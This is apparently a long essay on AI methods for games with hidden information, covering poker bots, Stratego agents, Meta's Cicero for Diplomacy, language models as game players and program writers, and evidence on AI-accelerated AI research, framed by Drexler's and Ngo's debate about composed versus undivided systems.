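OpenAI Five and AlphaStar handled partly hidden maps without searching ahead. Go and chess programs get much of their strength from search, so researchers who wanted similar strength in poker or Stratego needed a search method that works when each player has information the others can't see. Diplomacy adds private conversation between players. Together, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy test Ngo's case for undivided systems against Drexler's case for specialised parts.

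### Why AlphaZero's search breaks down

AlphaZero's search relies on every position having a single value. When players hide information, a position's value depends on what each side believes, and those beliefs depend on how often a player would make each move. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, paper earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0 on average, and rock and scissors also earn 0. A search that looks one move ahead therefore can't distinguish the right mixture from playing rock every time, even though an opponent who noticed that habit would win every game with paper.

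One remedy is to make the beliefs part of the position. If two players each hold one of 52 cards, the program describes the position by the public moves plus 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. This fuller description does have a single value, which a value network can learn. The computation required grows with the number of possibilities for what a player is hiding. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, and Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces.

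### What Libratus and Pluribus built for poker

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Its successor Pluribus played the six-player game, and Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that it was stronger than top professionals.

Both programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a general method for games with hidden information. The program plays against itself and keeps a running total of regret for each action, meaning how much more it would have earned by always choosing that action. It then chooses action a with probability

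p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

where R⁺ is the regret, or zero if the regret is negative, and the sum covers all the actions. If the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 6, 2 and −4, the next round's probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The probabilities keep shifting, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average over many rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

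CFR would work for any such game that is small enough. No-limit hold'em is far too big, with up to 20,000 possible actions at a single decision, so the developers built three things around CFR.

- **Abstraction.** They shrank the game by treating similar hands as identical and allowing only a few bet sizes. CFR then produced a complete but coarse strategy for the smaller game, called a blueprint.
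- **Search of the remaining game.** Libratus followed the blueprint early in a hand, then computed a finer strategy for the rest of it, taking account of the exact bet its opponent had made. Six players make that too expensive, so Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead. At the end of each line it let every player choose among several ways of finishing the hand: the blueprint, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often.
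- **Repairs between sessions.** While the professionals slept, Libratus computed responses to bet sizes that they had used and its blueprint lacked.

The search also relied on features of poker. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) explain in *Student of Games* that poker players generally take turns and every bet is public, so Libratus's previous search always contained the figures it needed for a new one. Sandholm, who helped build Pluribus, writes with Zhang in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) that Pluribus would not have been feasible without optimisations specific to poker. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the project also used the judgement of Darren Elias, a four-time World Poker Tour champion, who played against the bots and told the researchers about the bots' mistakes.

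All this specialised design needed very little computing. The Pluribus paper, quoted in the commentary *Let’s Read*, puts the cost of producing the blueprint at about $144 of rented computing. Carnegie Mellon University gives figures for both programs:

| | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 2 | 6 |
| Core-hours to compute the strategy | about 15 million | 12,400 |
| Processor cores during play | 1,400 | 28 |

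Pluribus needed about a 1,200th of the computation that Libratus used to prepare, even though its game had more players. A heavily specialised system can therefore be among the cheapest to train. Pluribus's $144 training cost doesn't include the years of poker research that made such a small computation possible.

Later poker programs used less of this knowledge. DeepStack, a rival of Libratus, had learned the value of belief states from randomly generated examples, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from stones scattered at random on the board. Its developers made this workable with hand-made features and expert knowledge of which situations to sample. ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues built at Facebook, learns from examples generated by self-play and still beat a top professional at two-player hold'em. In games without hidden information, it reduces to an algorithm similar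 to AlphaZero.

### One algorithm for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard

Student of Games, from DeepMind, is the most direct attempt to play games with and without hidden information using one system. Its search grows a tree of likely continuations, much as AlphaZero's does, but between expansions it runs CFR on the tree, so it can find mixed strategies. A single network supplies the values and suggested moves. Schmid and colleagues prove that the method approaches perfect play as computing power and the network's accuracy increase.

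"Student of Games" tests its algorithm on four games, including Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive who reveals his location only on certain turns.

| Game | Specialist opponent | Result for Student of Games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | AlphaZero, with equal simulations | 172 Elo points weaker |
| Chess | Stockfish 8, 16 threads and 4 seconds a move | 110 points weaker |
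| Go | AlphaZero, with equal simulations | 1,169 points weaker |
| Poker | Slumbot, the best openly available program | Won 0.007 big blinds a hand |
| Scotland Yard | PimBot, with 10 million simulations a move | Won 55% of games using 400 simulations |

An Elo deficit of 172 points means scoring about 27%, while a deficit of 1,169 means scoring about one point in 800 games. Generality therefore weakened play moderately in chess and enormously in Go. Schmid and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's kind of search is more efficient when no information is hidden. In poker, ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 0.045 big blinds a hand, while a specialised program called Supremus had beaten Slumbot by 0.176. Student of Games beat the best specialist only in Scotland Yard, a game few people had worked on.

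Student of Games also relied on some design choices by its builders. It used AlphaZero's network design and inputs for chess and Go, and a simpler network for the other two games. In poker it could only fold, call or make one size of bet, which was drawn at random for each hand from between half the pot and the whole pot. It had a separately trained network for each game, so it is a general component in the same sense as AlphaZero.

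The worst limitation of Student of Games is that it has to list everything the players might be hiding. It can do this for two poker cards or the fugitive's location in Scotland Yard, but not for 40 hidden pieces in Stratego.

### Stratego on two budgets

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, then moves them towards the enemy, and learns what an opposing piece is only when one of their own fights it. The player who captures the other's Flag wins. DeepMind's DeepNash relies on learning alone, without search. It modifies self-play so that strategies settle near an equilibrium instead of cycling. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes a network with four outputs, for judging the position, placing the pieces, choosing which piece to move and deciding where it goes.

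Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) presented Ataraxos in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. A revised version, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, also covers three other games and compares Ataraxos with DeepNash in detail.

| | DeepNash (2022) | Ataraxos (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 GPUs for a week, 4 GPUs for four days |
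| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Trained networks | One, with four outputs | Three: setup, moves and beliefs |
| Search during play | None | 1,000 simulated lines a move |
| Authors | 34 | 6 |
| Against Pim Niemeijer | Lost in a demonstration | Won 15, lost 1, drew 4 |

DeepNash's training cost is approximate because one of its developers recalled the length of training from memory, but no plausible error would eliminate a difference of several hundredfold.

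The difference in strength is also larger than the published rankings suggest. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on the Gravon site, but Sokota and colleagues point out that most serious players had left by then, and the site's final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. Those who met DeepNash didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. Niemeijer, by contrast, had three weeks to study Ataraxos, knew it would not adapt to him, and earned $100 for each win. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it. Sokota's team asked for a match between Ataraxos and DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

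Ataraxos avoids listing all the possibilities by sampling them. Its belief network has learned from self-play to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player has seen. In a position with 20 legal moves, the program draws about 50 plausible arrangements and tries each move in each one. Its move network then plays both sides for the next 39 moves, and the program averages the network's forecasts of the result. It chooses its move at random with probabilities proportional to

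(e^q × ρ^α × π^β)^(1/(α + β))

where q is the move's average forecast, π is the probability the move network gave it, and ρ is its probability under near-random play. The constants α = 0.002 and β = 0.02 stop the search from departing too far from the other two. Suppose π and ρ treat two moves equally, but the forecasts are 0.10 and 0.08 on a scale from −1 to +1. The first is then e^(0.02/0.022) ≈ 2.5 times as likely as the second, so the program usually plays the better move without becoming predictable.

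Tests of the separate parts help to answer Ngo. The move network alone rates 2,095 Elo, and the full search raises this to 2,218. If the search uses the beliefs that would follow from random play instead of the learned ones, the rating is 2,148. The belief network therefore seems to account for over half of the gain from search, although the margins of error for the two searches overlap slightly. Without the term that keeps the search close to the move network, the rating falls to 1,733.

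Sokota and colleagues used separate networks for setting up the pieces and moving them. They considered training a single model end to end, but thought it would have to accommodate "two unrelated tasks". The two networks also did best with different designs and learning settings. Here engineers are making Drexler's argument from specialisation for practical reasons. DeepNash combined the two jobs and played worse than their system, but the systems differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the combination.

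### How much of Ataraxos belongs to Stratego

Ataraxos learned without human games, but its builders gave it a lot of guidance about what to notice. The network's input contains 455 grids describing the board and its history, plus 32 recording recent moves. Some grids mark pieces that have fled from a known enemy piece or passed up a chance to attack. Others record how each captured piece died, in six categories, or which pieces have moved to protect others. All of this can be derived from the record of play, but to think of tracking it, the builders had to know something that isn't in the rules, which is that a piece's past behaviour gives away its rank.

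Learning might eventually replace those grids. Sokota and colleagues found that the belief network performed much better for the amount of computing it used when it learned directly from the sequence of past positions. The same change brought no immediate benefit in reinforcement learning, because it took too much memory and time.

The simulator also took specialised work. Sokota's team wrote it for GPUs, aimed for about 10 million board updates a second, and made it able to reconstruct past positions on demand. Competitive Stratego bans shuttling a piece back and forth or endlessly chasing another piece, and the chasing rule requires checking the game's history at every move. In training, the team ended games in a draw after 100 moves without a battle, instead of the 200 used online, because the shorter limit produced a better player.

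The team kept the same design for Barrage, a Stratego variant with eight pieces a side, and changed the settings. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three leading players, three of them without search. Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players cooperate against a third, needed more changes. The Hanabi version used networks that earlier researchers had designed for the game, and the *dou dizhu* version split each play into a series of smaller choices. Both set new records against earlier programs. Each Hanabi policy network trained for two days and each belief network for one day, on a single GPU. The *dou dizhu* policy network trained for two days and its belief network for eight hours, on four GPUs.

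The recipe carried over, but less automatically than MuZero did from one Atari game to another. Sokota and colleagues adjusted networks, learning rates and search depth for each game, and each game needed a simulator. They limit their claim for the method to problems where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

### Simpler training and borrowed parts

Much of the specialised work on algorithms for hidden information may have been unnecessary. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared specialised game-theoretic algorithms with generic ones such as PPO, which was used to train OpenAI Five. They measured exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win, in five games where they could compute it exactly. Over 7,000 training runs, the specialised algorithms did not outperform the generic ones.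 Four of the researchers also built Ataraxos, so the two results don't come from independent groups.

Schmid and colleagues had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion about ordinary reinforcement learning, but their results are compatible with this one. In a six-card poker game, a perfect opponent could win about 1,300 thousandths of a chip per hand from one method that learns the value of each action, and about 900 from another. It could win only 78 thousandths from a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, as PPO does. The failures may have come largely from the choice of generic method.

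The Generals.io agent is further evidence from outside that group. Straka and colleagues trained one transformer by plain self-play, without human games, shaped rewards or the populations of opponents used in earlier approaches. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. The generic training still benefited from two refinements that don't depend on the rules of Generals.io: playing with a running average of the network's past weights, and learning only from the moves whose results differed most from expectations.

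Zhang and Sandholm took almost the opposite approach in Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Their program, Obscuro, combines a general search method for hidden-information games with Stockfish's position-evaluation network, which others had built for ordinary chess. It beat the top-ranked human 16–4 on consumer hardware.

Older search methods need to consider every position connected by chains of "I think that you think" reasoning. There can be 10¹⁸ such positions in this game, compared with 1.6 million in two-player hold'em. Obscuro samples a few hundred of the positions consistent with what it has seen. It also drops a position from its search tree if it knows the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. This shortcut can lose relevant information in theory, but it works well in practice.

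Zhang and Sandholm tested how much the part borrowed from Stockfish contributed by replacing it with a simple count of pieces and visible squares. The full program scored 82% against this simpler version, so the specialist part added a great deal. The general search was still valuable without it, since the simpler version scored 55% against the previous best program.

Obscuro fits Drexler's idea of composing existing components better than Libratus does, because it reuses Stockfish's network, which was already used for ordinary chess. This reuse depends on Fog of War chess resembling ordinary chess. For less familiar games, Zhang and Sandholm suggest learning the evaluation through reinforcement learning.

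Researchers have also begun to do this kind of search without giving the program the rules, as MuZero did for Go. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) describes a method that learns a simplified model of the game and searches within it. In small games, its strategies were less exploitable than those of DeepNash's learning method trained alongside it. The work does not cover games with chance events, such as poker.

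### How Cicero turned plans into messages

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. An attack usually needs another player's support, but players don't have to keep their promises.

Self-play is less reliable in Diplomacy than in poker or Stratego. Schmid and colleagues note that a Nash equilibrium gives a much weaker guarantee outside two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. An earlier Diplomacy program trained without human data reached human level only in a two-player version. In the full game, a program has to cooperate with people whose habits it cannot work out from the rules.

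Meta therefore began with human games. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of about 125,000 games from the site webDiplomacy.net. About 40,000 of them included conversation, and the dataset held nearly 13 million messages. It raised privacy concerns because players' messages can contain personal information.

The path from these data to a sent message ran through several parts:

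1. **The dialogue model.** Meta took a language model with 2.7 billion adjustable numbers, already trained on general text, and trained it further on the Diplomacy messages.

2. **The labelled intents.** An intent is a set of orders that the sender plans for itself and hopes for from the recipient. The recorded messages had no such labels, so the team trained another model to infer the likely orders behind each message and attached its guesses to the training data. The dialogue model thereby learned to write messages that fit a given plan.

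3. **The planning module.** This module predicted what every player would do from the board and the conversations, then looked for better orders without straying too far from human behaviour. A value network trained by self-play estimated how good the resulting positions were.

4. **The message filters.** The dialogue model wrote candidate messages for the chosen plan. Other models then removed those that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would damage Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack to its victim.

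The planning module weighed human habit against advantage using a formula much like the one in Ataraxos's search:

p(a) ∝ h(a) × e^(u(a)/λ)

Here h(a) is the probability that a human would choose orders a, u(a) is the expected value of those orders, and a higher λ keeps the plan closer to human habits. Suppose, as an invented example, that humans support an ally 80% of the time and attack the ally the other 20%, and that attacking is worth 0.04 more. The module then attacks about 27% of the time with λ = 0.1 and about 65% of the time with λ = 0.02. The setting matters because a planner that ignored human habits would misjudge what its partners would do, and they would find it hard to work with.

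Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, or about 132 a game, and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice the average of its 82 opponents. The games allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, which may have suited a program that can write to six people at once.

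Cicero's filters missed some messages that misdescribed the board or contradicted its own plans. The system also modelled conversation only in terms of the current turn's orders, so it could not plan messages to build trust for later in the game, which is a large part of what good human players do.

### Is Cicero a composed system in Drexler's sense?

Cicero's organisation closely matches the one Drexler describes, in which people combine components that each do a bounded job. Its 26 listed authors decided where planning would stop and language begin. The planning side and the language side communicated through a list of orders that people can read, so Meta could inspect a plan before Cicero wrote any messages about it. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) discusses agents that could negotiate and work with people outside the game, but the finished parts served only Diplomacy, because the planner handled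 only that game's orders and the dialogue model needed an intent made of them. Only the original language model and the planning method were reusable, so Cicero is a composed product more than a collection of services that other clients could call on.

Cicero's best-known limit also supports Ngo's objection to having people specify each part's job. Meta connected the system's planning to its messages through intents that could express "move this army to Burgundy" but not "keep this player friendly until 1905". This made messages easier to control but restricted what Cicero could negotiate about. A system trained as a whole might have learned a richer connection, although with the language models of 2022 it might equally have produced fluent messages unrelated to its moves.

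### Are separate parts necessary?

Hidden information does not require parts built for a particular game. The Generals.io agent handled it with one network and generic training, and the Barrage player beat champions with two networks and no search. Separate parts still help at the highest level, as the gain from Ataraxos's search and belief network shows. Ngo's prediction that an undivided system would win has therefore not yet come true in Stratego. But those parts do the same jobs in Stratego, Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, so work on them is shared across games. This supports the general-methods reading, since Libratus and Pluribus needed much more that was specific to poker. Most of what remains specific to each game is in the simulator, the input and the settings.

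It is still unclear whether negotiation needs specialised parts. Cicero shows that a divided system can play well among people, but no undivided system played in the same league, so its success doesn't show that the division was necessary. Drexler's argument is more plausible here than in Stratego, because writing a persuasive message and calculating a set of orders draw on different data. But it is weaker than it looks, because using conversation to shape later turns, a skill Cicero lacked, involves both tasks. One way to test the argument would be to train a single model on moves and messages together and enter it in the same kind of league.

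## Whether AI can now do the per-game engineering itself

Building Cicero, which plays one game, took a large team and several purpose-trained models. A commercial language model can read a description of almost any game and reply with a move, so if it played well enough, nobody would need to build a separate player. It can also write programs, so it could do the engineers' work of building a player for each game. So far, language models look more useful for writing game-playing programs than for choosing moves themselves.

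### Language models as players

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, runs Game Arena, a public platform where language models play games against each other. It began with chess in 2025, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and the party game Werewolf.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports full leagues for models available in February 2026. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. A model received the position and the moves so far as text. It had no tools, no extra training and no list of legal moves, and it lost the game if it failed to give a legal move in four tries. In poker, each pair played 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. The two models played every deal twice, swapping cards the second time, to reduce the effect of luck.

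| Model | Chess rating | Poker: big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

The chess scale sets the weakest model in the league at 0, so it compares these models only with one another.

Skill at chess was a poor guide to skill at poker. Gemini 3 Pro led the chess league but lost money at poker, where it folded 44% of the time when an opponent raised against its big blind, a forced bet. GPT-5.2 folded 8% of the time in that situation and was the only model to win money against every opponent. It won 0.47 big blinds a hand, about ten times the margin by which the poker program ReBeL beat Slumbot. But all of GPT-5.2's opponents were language models, and one of them lost almost one big blind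 a hand, so these results can't show how GPT-5.2 would do against Libratus or a professional.

Werewolf bears on whether one undivided model can both negotiate and plan, a question Cicero left open. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. Across 31,472 games, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings and made a positive contribution in every role. The same model wrote the arguments and cast the votes, without a separate planning module. This gives some support to Ngo's view that people needn't divide up the job in advance, but only language models took part, and their habits may differ from people's.

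These players still needed a little per-game engineering. People wrote the software that runs each game and the text that describes it to the models. Professional poker players advised on the poker prompt, which told the models to maximise their expected winnings and to start from the strategy that game theory recommends. Without that instruction, a model might reasonably have protected its chips or tried to be entertaining. In chess, the models nearly always chose the Sicilian Defence, so the team added a second league with 20 set openings. This was far less work than OpenAI Five required, but it was also work on the interface and supplied knowledge.

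### How far they are from the engines

OpenAI's o3 won Kaggle's chess exhibition in 2025. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was rated 316 points above o3, which corresponds to an expected score of 86% against it. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had newer models each play 32 games against eight chess engines of varying strength, then converted the results to the rating scale of Lichess, an online chess site. These ratings can be compared with those of people and of a chess-only network from DeepMind, whose Lichess rating appears in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

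| Player | Type | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's chess transformer (2024) | Chess-only network, no search | 2,895 |
| Median grandmaster | Human | 2,730 |
| Queen | Language model with a chess network inside | 2,697 |
| Median FIDE Master | Human | 2,470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General language model | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General language model | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General language model | 1,822 |

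A rating based on 32 games can easily be off by 100 points, so it is uncertain whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. Both trail the specialist chess programs by far more than that. By these ratings, DeepMind's chess transformer would score about 98% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it has only 270 million parameters and doesn't look ahead. Engines that search are stronger still. On a separate scale for computer chess, Stockfish was rated 3,652 in April 2026, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, was rated 3,444.

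None of the general models in these tests was superhuman at chess. The best rated below the median FIDE Master, a title two ranks below grandmaster. But neither test included Google's newer Gemini 4 models, and the jump from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro took only months, so the gap may already be narrower. The poker league included no superhuman program, so there is no measured gap in poker.

### Joining a specialist to a language model

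A language model that can call Stockfish plays as well as Stockfish, but only by passing on the engine's moves. Bhaskar and colleagues built a closer combination, named Queen. They took a chess network from the Leela project and a small language model that had seen little or no chess, and added layers through which the language model receives the chess network's internal description of a position. At first they trained only these layers and a few new tokens for squares and pieces. The training data consisted of questions with answers that software could verify, such as which pieces can give check. Early questions were about the current position, and later ones about positions up to eight moves ahead.

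Queen then learned to explain moves from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for 15,000 positions. It improved through a loop borrowed from AlphaZero. Queen explained a position, then the positions after its three most promising moves. Another language model merged these into a better explanation of the original position, and Queen trained on the result. Stockfish filtered out the mistakes. Seven rounds of this loop raised Queen's rating from 1,782 to 2,697.

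Most of this strength depends on the specialist chess network. When the researchers replaced the network with a plain list of the pieces and their squares, the rating of the early version of Queen fell from 1,782 to 514, the rating they gave to a model that had lost all 32 of its games. Yet Queen does more than repeat the network's choices. In positions with at least five reasonable moves, it picked a different move 54% of the time.

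One variant is awkward for Sutton's view. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's examples with explanations generated from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation rules. That version began at 2,115 instead of 1,782, and after three rounds of improvement it still led by 2,497 to 2,346. The old rules were a better source of chess lessons than a leading general model. Sutton could answer that the lead shrank from 333 points to 151.

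### One architecture for many tasks

Drexler doubted in 2019 that one network architecture would prove best at tasks as different as Go, recognising faces and translation. The Transformer's success since then gives reason to question that. Researchers designed it for language, but Leela's current network, DeepMind's chess transformer and the Generals.io agent are also based on it. Taken literally, Drexler's doubt still holds in chess, because the top engine, Stockfish, evaluates positions with a small network of another kind. Stockfish also searches differently from Leela, though, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of the network. Using one architecture for everything now looks like much less of a disadvantage than it did when Drexler wrote.

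His claim that trained products stay narrow has held up better. The strong chess networks share a design with language models, but their developers trained them on chess. The general models have thousands of times as many parameters as DeepMind's chess transformer and still play much worse. They are also currently more expensive for anyone who wants only good chess moves.

### Turning a rulebook into a player

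In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the simulator for a game and used tree search to choose moves. The simulator, which they call a code world model, computes the legal moves, the position after each move and the final result. DeepMind's programmers wrote this part by hand for AlphaZero.

For a card game, one run goes as follows:

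1. The agent plays a few complete games at random. The system records what each player saw, the legal moves, the hidden cards and the rewards.
2. The language model receives the rules in ordinary English together with these records. It writes a Python program in the format of OpenSpiel, an existing library of games.
3. Software turns every recorded move into tests, which check that the program produces the same next position, the same legal moves and the same reward.
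4. When a test fails, the error message goes back to the language model, which revises the program. The system can keep several drafts at once and usually picks for revision one that passes many tests or has had few revisions. This continues until a draft passes everything or the budget runs out.
5. The language model writes a second function that guesses the hidden cards from what one player has seen. Software replays each guess to check that it would have led to the same observations.
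6. The language model writes several functions that estimate who is ahead. No correct answers exist to test these against, so they compete in a tournament and the system keeps the winner.
7. In a real match, Monte Carlo tree search tries out moves inside the finished program and chooses one.

The main version trains no neural network for the game, so most of the work of adding a game is the language model's drafting and revising. Lehrach and colleagues tried it on ten games, half of them with hidden information. They invented four of the games so that the language model couldn't have read about them. In nine of the ten games, the resulting players did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves.

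This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can reduce the per-game work MuZero left to people, most of which was building the simulator and encoding the moves. It also supports Drexler's argument from specialisation, because in nearly every game, having a language model build a narrow tool worked at least as well as having one work out each move.

The experiment is easier than real per-game engineering, though, because someone had already written a correct version of every game, and the records of random play came from it. For a game with no software, people would have to play by hand and write down what happened, or trust an unchecked program. Lehrach and colleagues did relax one condition in their "closed-deck" setting, where the records leave out the hidden cards and the tests check only what a player could have observed. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a weak opponent compared with the systems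 in earlier sections, so the result shows that AI can produce competent players on request, but not that it can produce superhuman ones.

A program can also pass every test and still play badly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeats the method on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, then examines whether accuracy on random games guarantees a program good enough to play with. It does not. Part of the trouble lies in rules that seldom come up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule matters once in 2,000 random moves and the records contain 300 moves. The chance that no test touches the rule is

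(1 − 1/2,000)^300 ≈ 0.86

so a program with that rule wrong would usually pass. Search then makes the error more harmful, because it looks for winning lines, and a line that wins only through an illegal move will look excellent. A programmer who knew the game would write a test for the rare rule. Until AI reliably does the same, somebody who understands the rules has to check the program.

Speed is another obstacle to using these programs for the hardest games. The Generals.io agent and Ataraxos both trained on simulators built to run millions of turns a second. A Python program is fast enough for search during play but far too slow for training on that scale. Jang's AI-assisted reconstruction of AlphaGo suggests that AI can help with the heavier engineering too, but he chose the project and judged the results, and he could draw on years of published work on Go.

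The simple version of this engineering should keep getting cheaper. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes training small language models to turn a description of a game's rules into a program that a search can use to play.

### Improving the learning algorithm

Lehrach's team supplied the search method ready-made. Other researchers at Google DeepMind have had AI work on the algorithms, which is effort shared across games. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) did this with CFR, the regret-based method behind Libratus. They used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the better-scoring versions become the starting points for further rewrites.

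Human researchers started from an existing variant of CFR and opened three parts of it to change: how it adds up regrets, how it turns regrets into probabilities, and how it averages its strategies over time. They chose four small training games, including toy versions of poker and a game of liar's dice, and scored each program by its exploitability (a perfect opponent's winnings) after 1,000 rounds. AlphaEvolve then picked a program, prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to modify it to reduce exploitability, ran the new version on the four games, and added it to the pool if it worked.

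The best program it found ranked first on 15 of the 18 games in the full test and in the top three on all of them, compared with human-designed algorithms. The program was complicated, so Li and colleagues removed its parts one at a time. The table converts their logarithmic scores into the typical factor by which exploitability rose when each part was removed.

| Part removed | On the four training games | On other games |
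|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the first 500 rounds when averaging | 180,000 times | 101 times |
| Forgetting negative regrets very quickly | 16,000 times | 12 times |
| Anticipating how regrets will change | 11 million times | 8 times |
| Boosting the latest regrets | 9 times | 1.6 times |
| Tracking how much regrets fluctuate | 7 times | 1.07 times |

The factors for the training games are huge partly because the full program had almost no exploitability on them. Tracking fluctuations cut exploitability by a factor of seven on those games but hardly at all on others, so AlphaEvolve had fitted part of its algorithm to the training games. The researchers kept the three parts at the top of the table and discarded the rest. On new games, their simpler version typically had 24% less exploitability than AlphaEvolve's original.

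Human judgement therefore improved the result after the search had finished, but this is fairly weak evidence of a lasting human role, because software could also remove parts one by one. The choice of games and score matters more. Every run lasted 1,000 rounds, and the AI settled on ignoring the first 500, which may not suit longer runs. The games were also small enough to compute exploitability exactly, which nobody can do for Stratego.

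In a related experiment, the same system rewrote the rule for choosing which earlier strategies to train against. AlphaStar's league made that choice with a formula its designers had written.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), a *Nature* paper by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, goes further in one respect, because its system had no human-written algorithm to edit. A neural network learned the update rule from the experience of many agents in many environments. This rule beat every existing one on the Atari benchmark and also did well in environments not used in the search. People still supplied the environments, the design of the rule-learning network and the aim of earning more reward. The discovered rule is a general component because it contains no instructions about any game, but each agent that uses it still has to learn its own game.

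### How much direction AI development still needs

Building a card-game simulator is a small job. A project on the scale of OpenAI Five also involves months of choosing methods, running large experiments and deciding what to change. The best evidence on whether AI can do that work comes from the companies that build AI.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

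AI can automate most of a project's coding without making the whole project much faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 3 + 70 = 73 days, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast. Faster coding would not have shortened OpenAI Five's months of training either.

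The 88% figure also measures how often people take part, not how much work they do. An engineer who spends a morning on a change counts the same as one who spends ten seconds choosing between two suggestions. So the figure rules out a development process that runs mostly without people, but human hours could still have fallen a lot.

Other evidence from the same autumn suggests further acceleration. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so it doesn't imply that scientists are no longer involved.

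The evaluation group METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. He takes the findings as a sign that AI may soon improve itself without people. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

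Inventing a method seems to be harder for AI than carrying one out. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could rediscover the gains from a recent training technique they hadn't read about, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and the best achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. This is only one technique, and agents might do better with another. But the task resembles getting from MuZero to Stochastic MuZero, which also needed a new idea.

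These measurements will go out of date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the relevant skills are becoming harder to measure.

### A development service or a general agent

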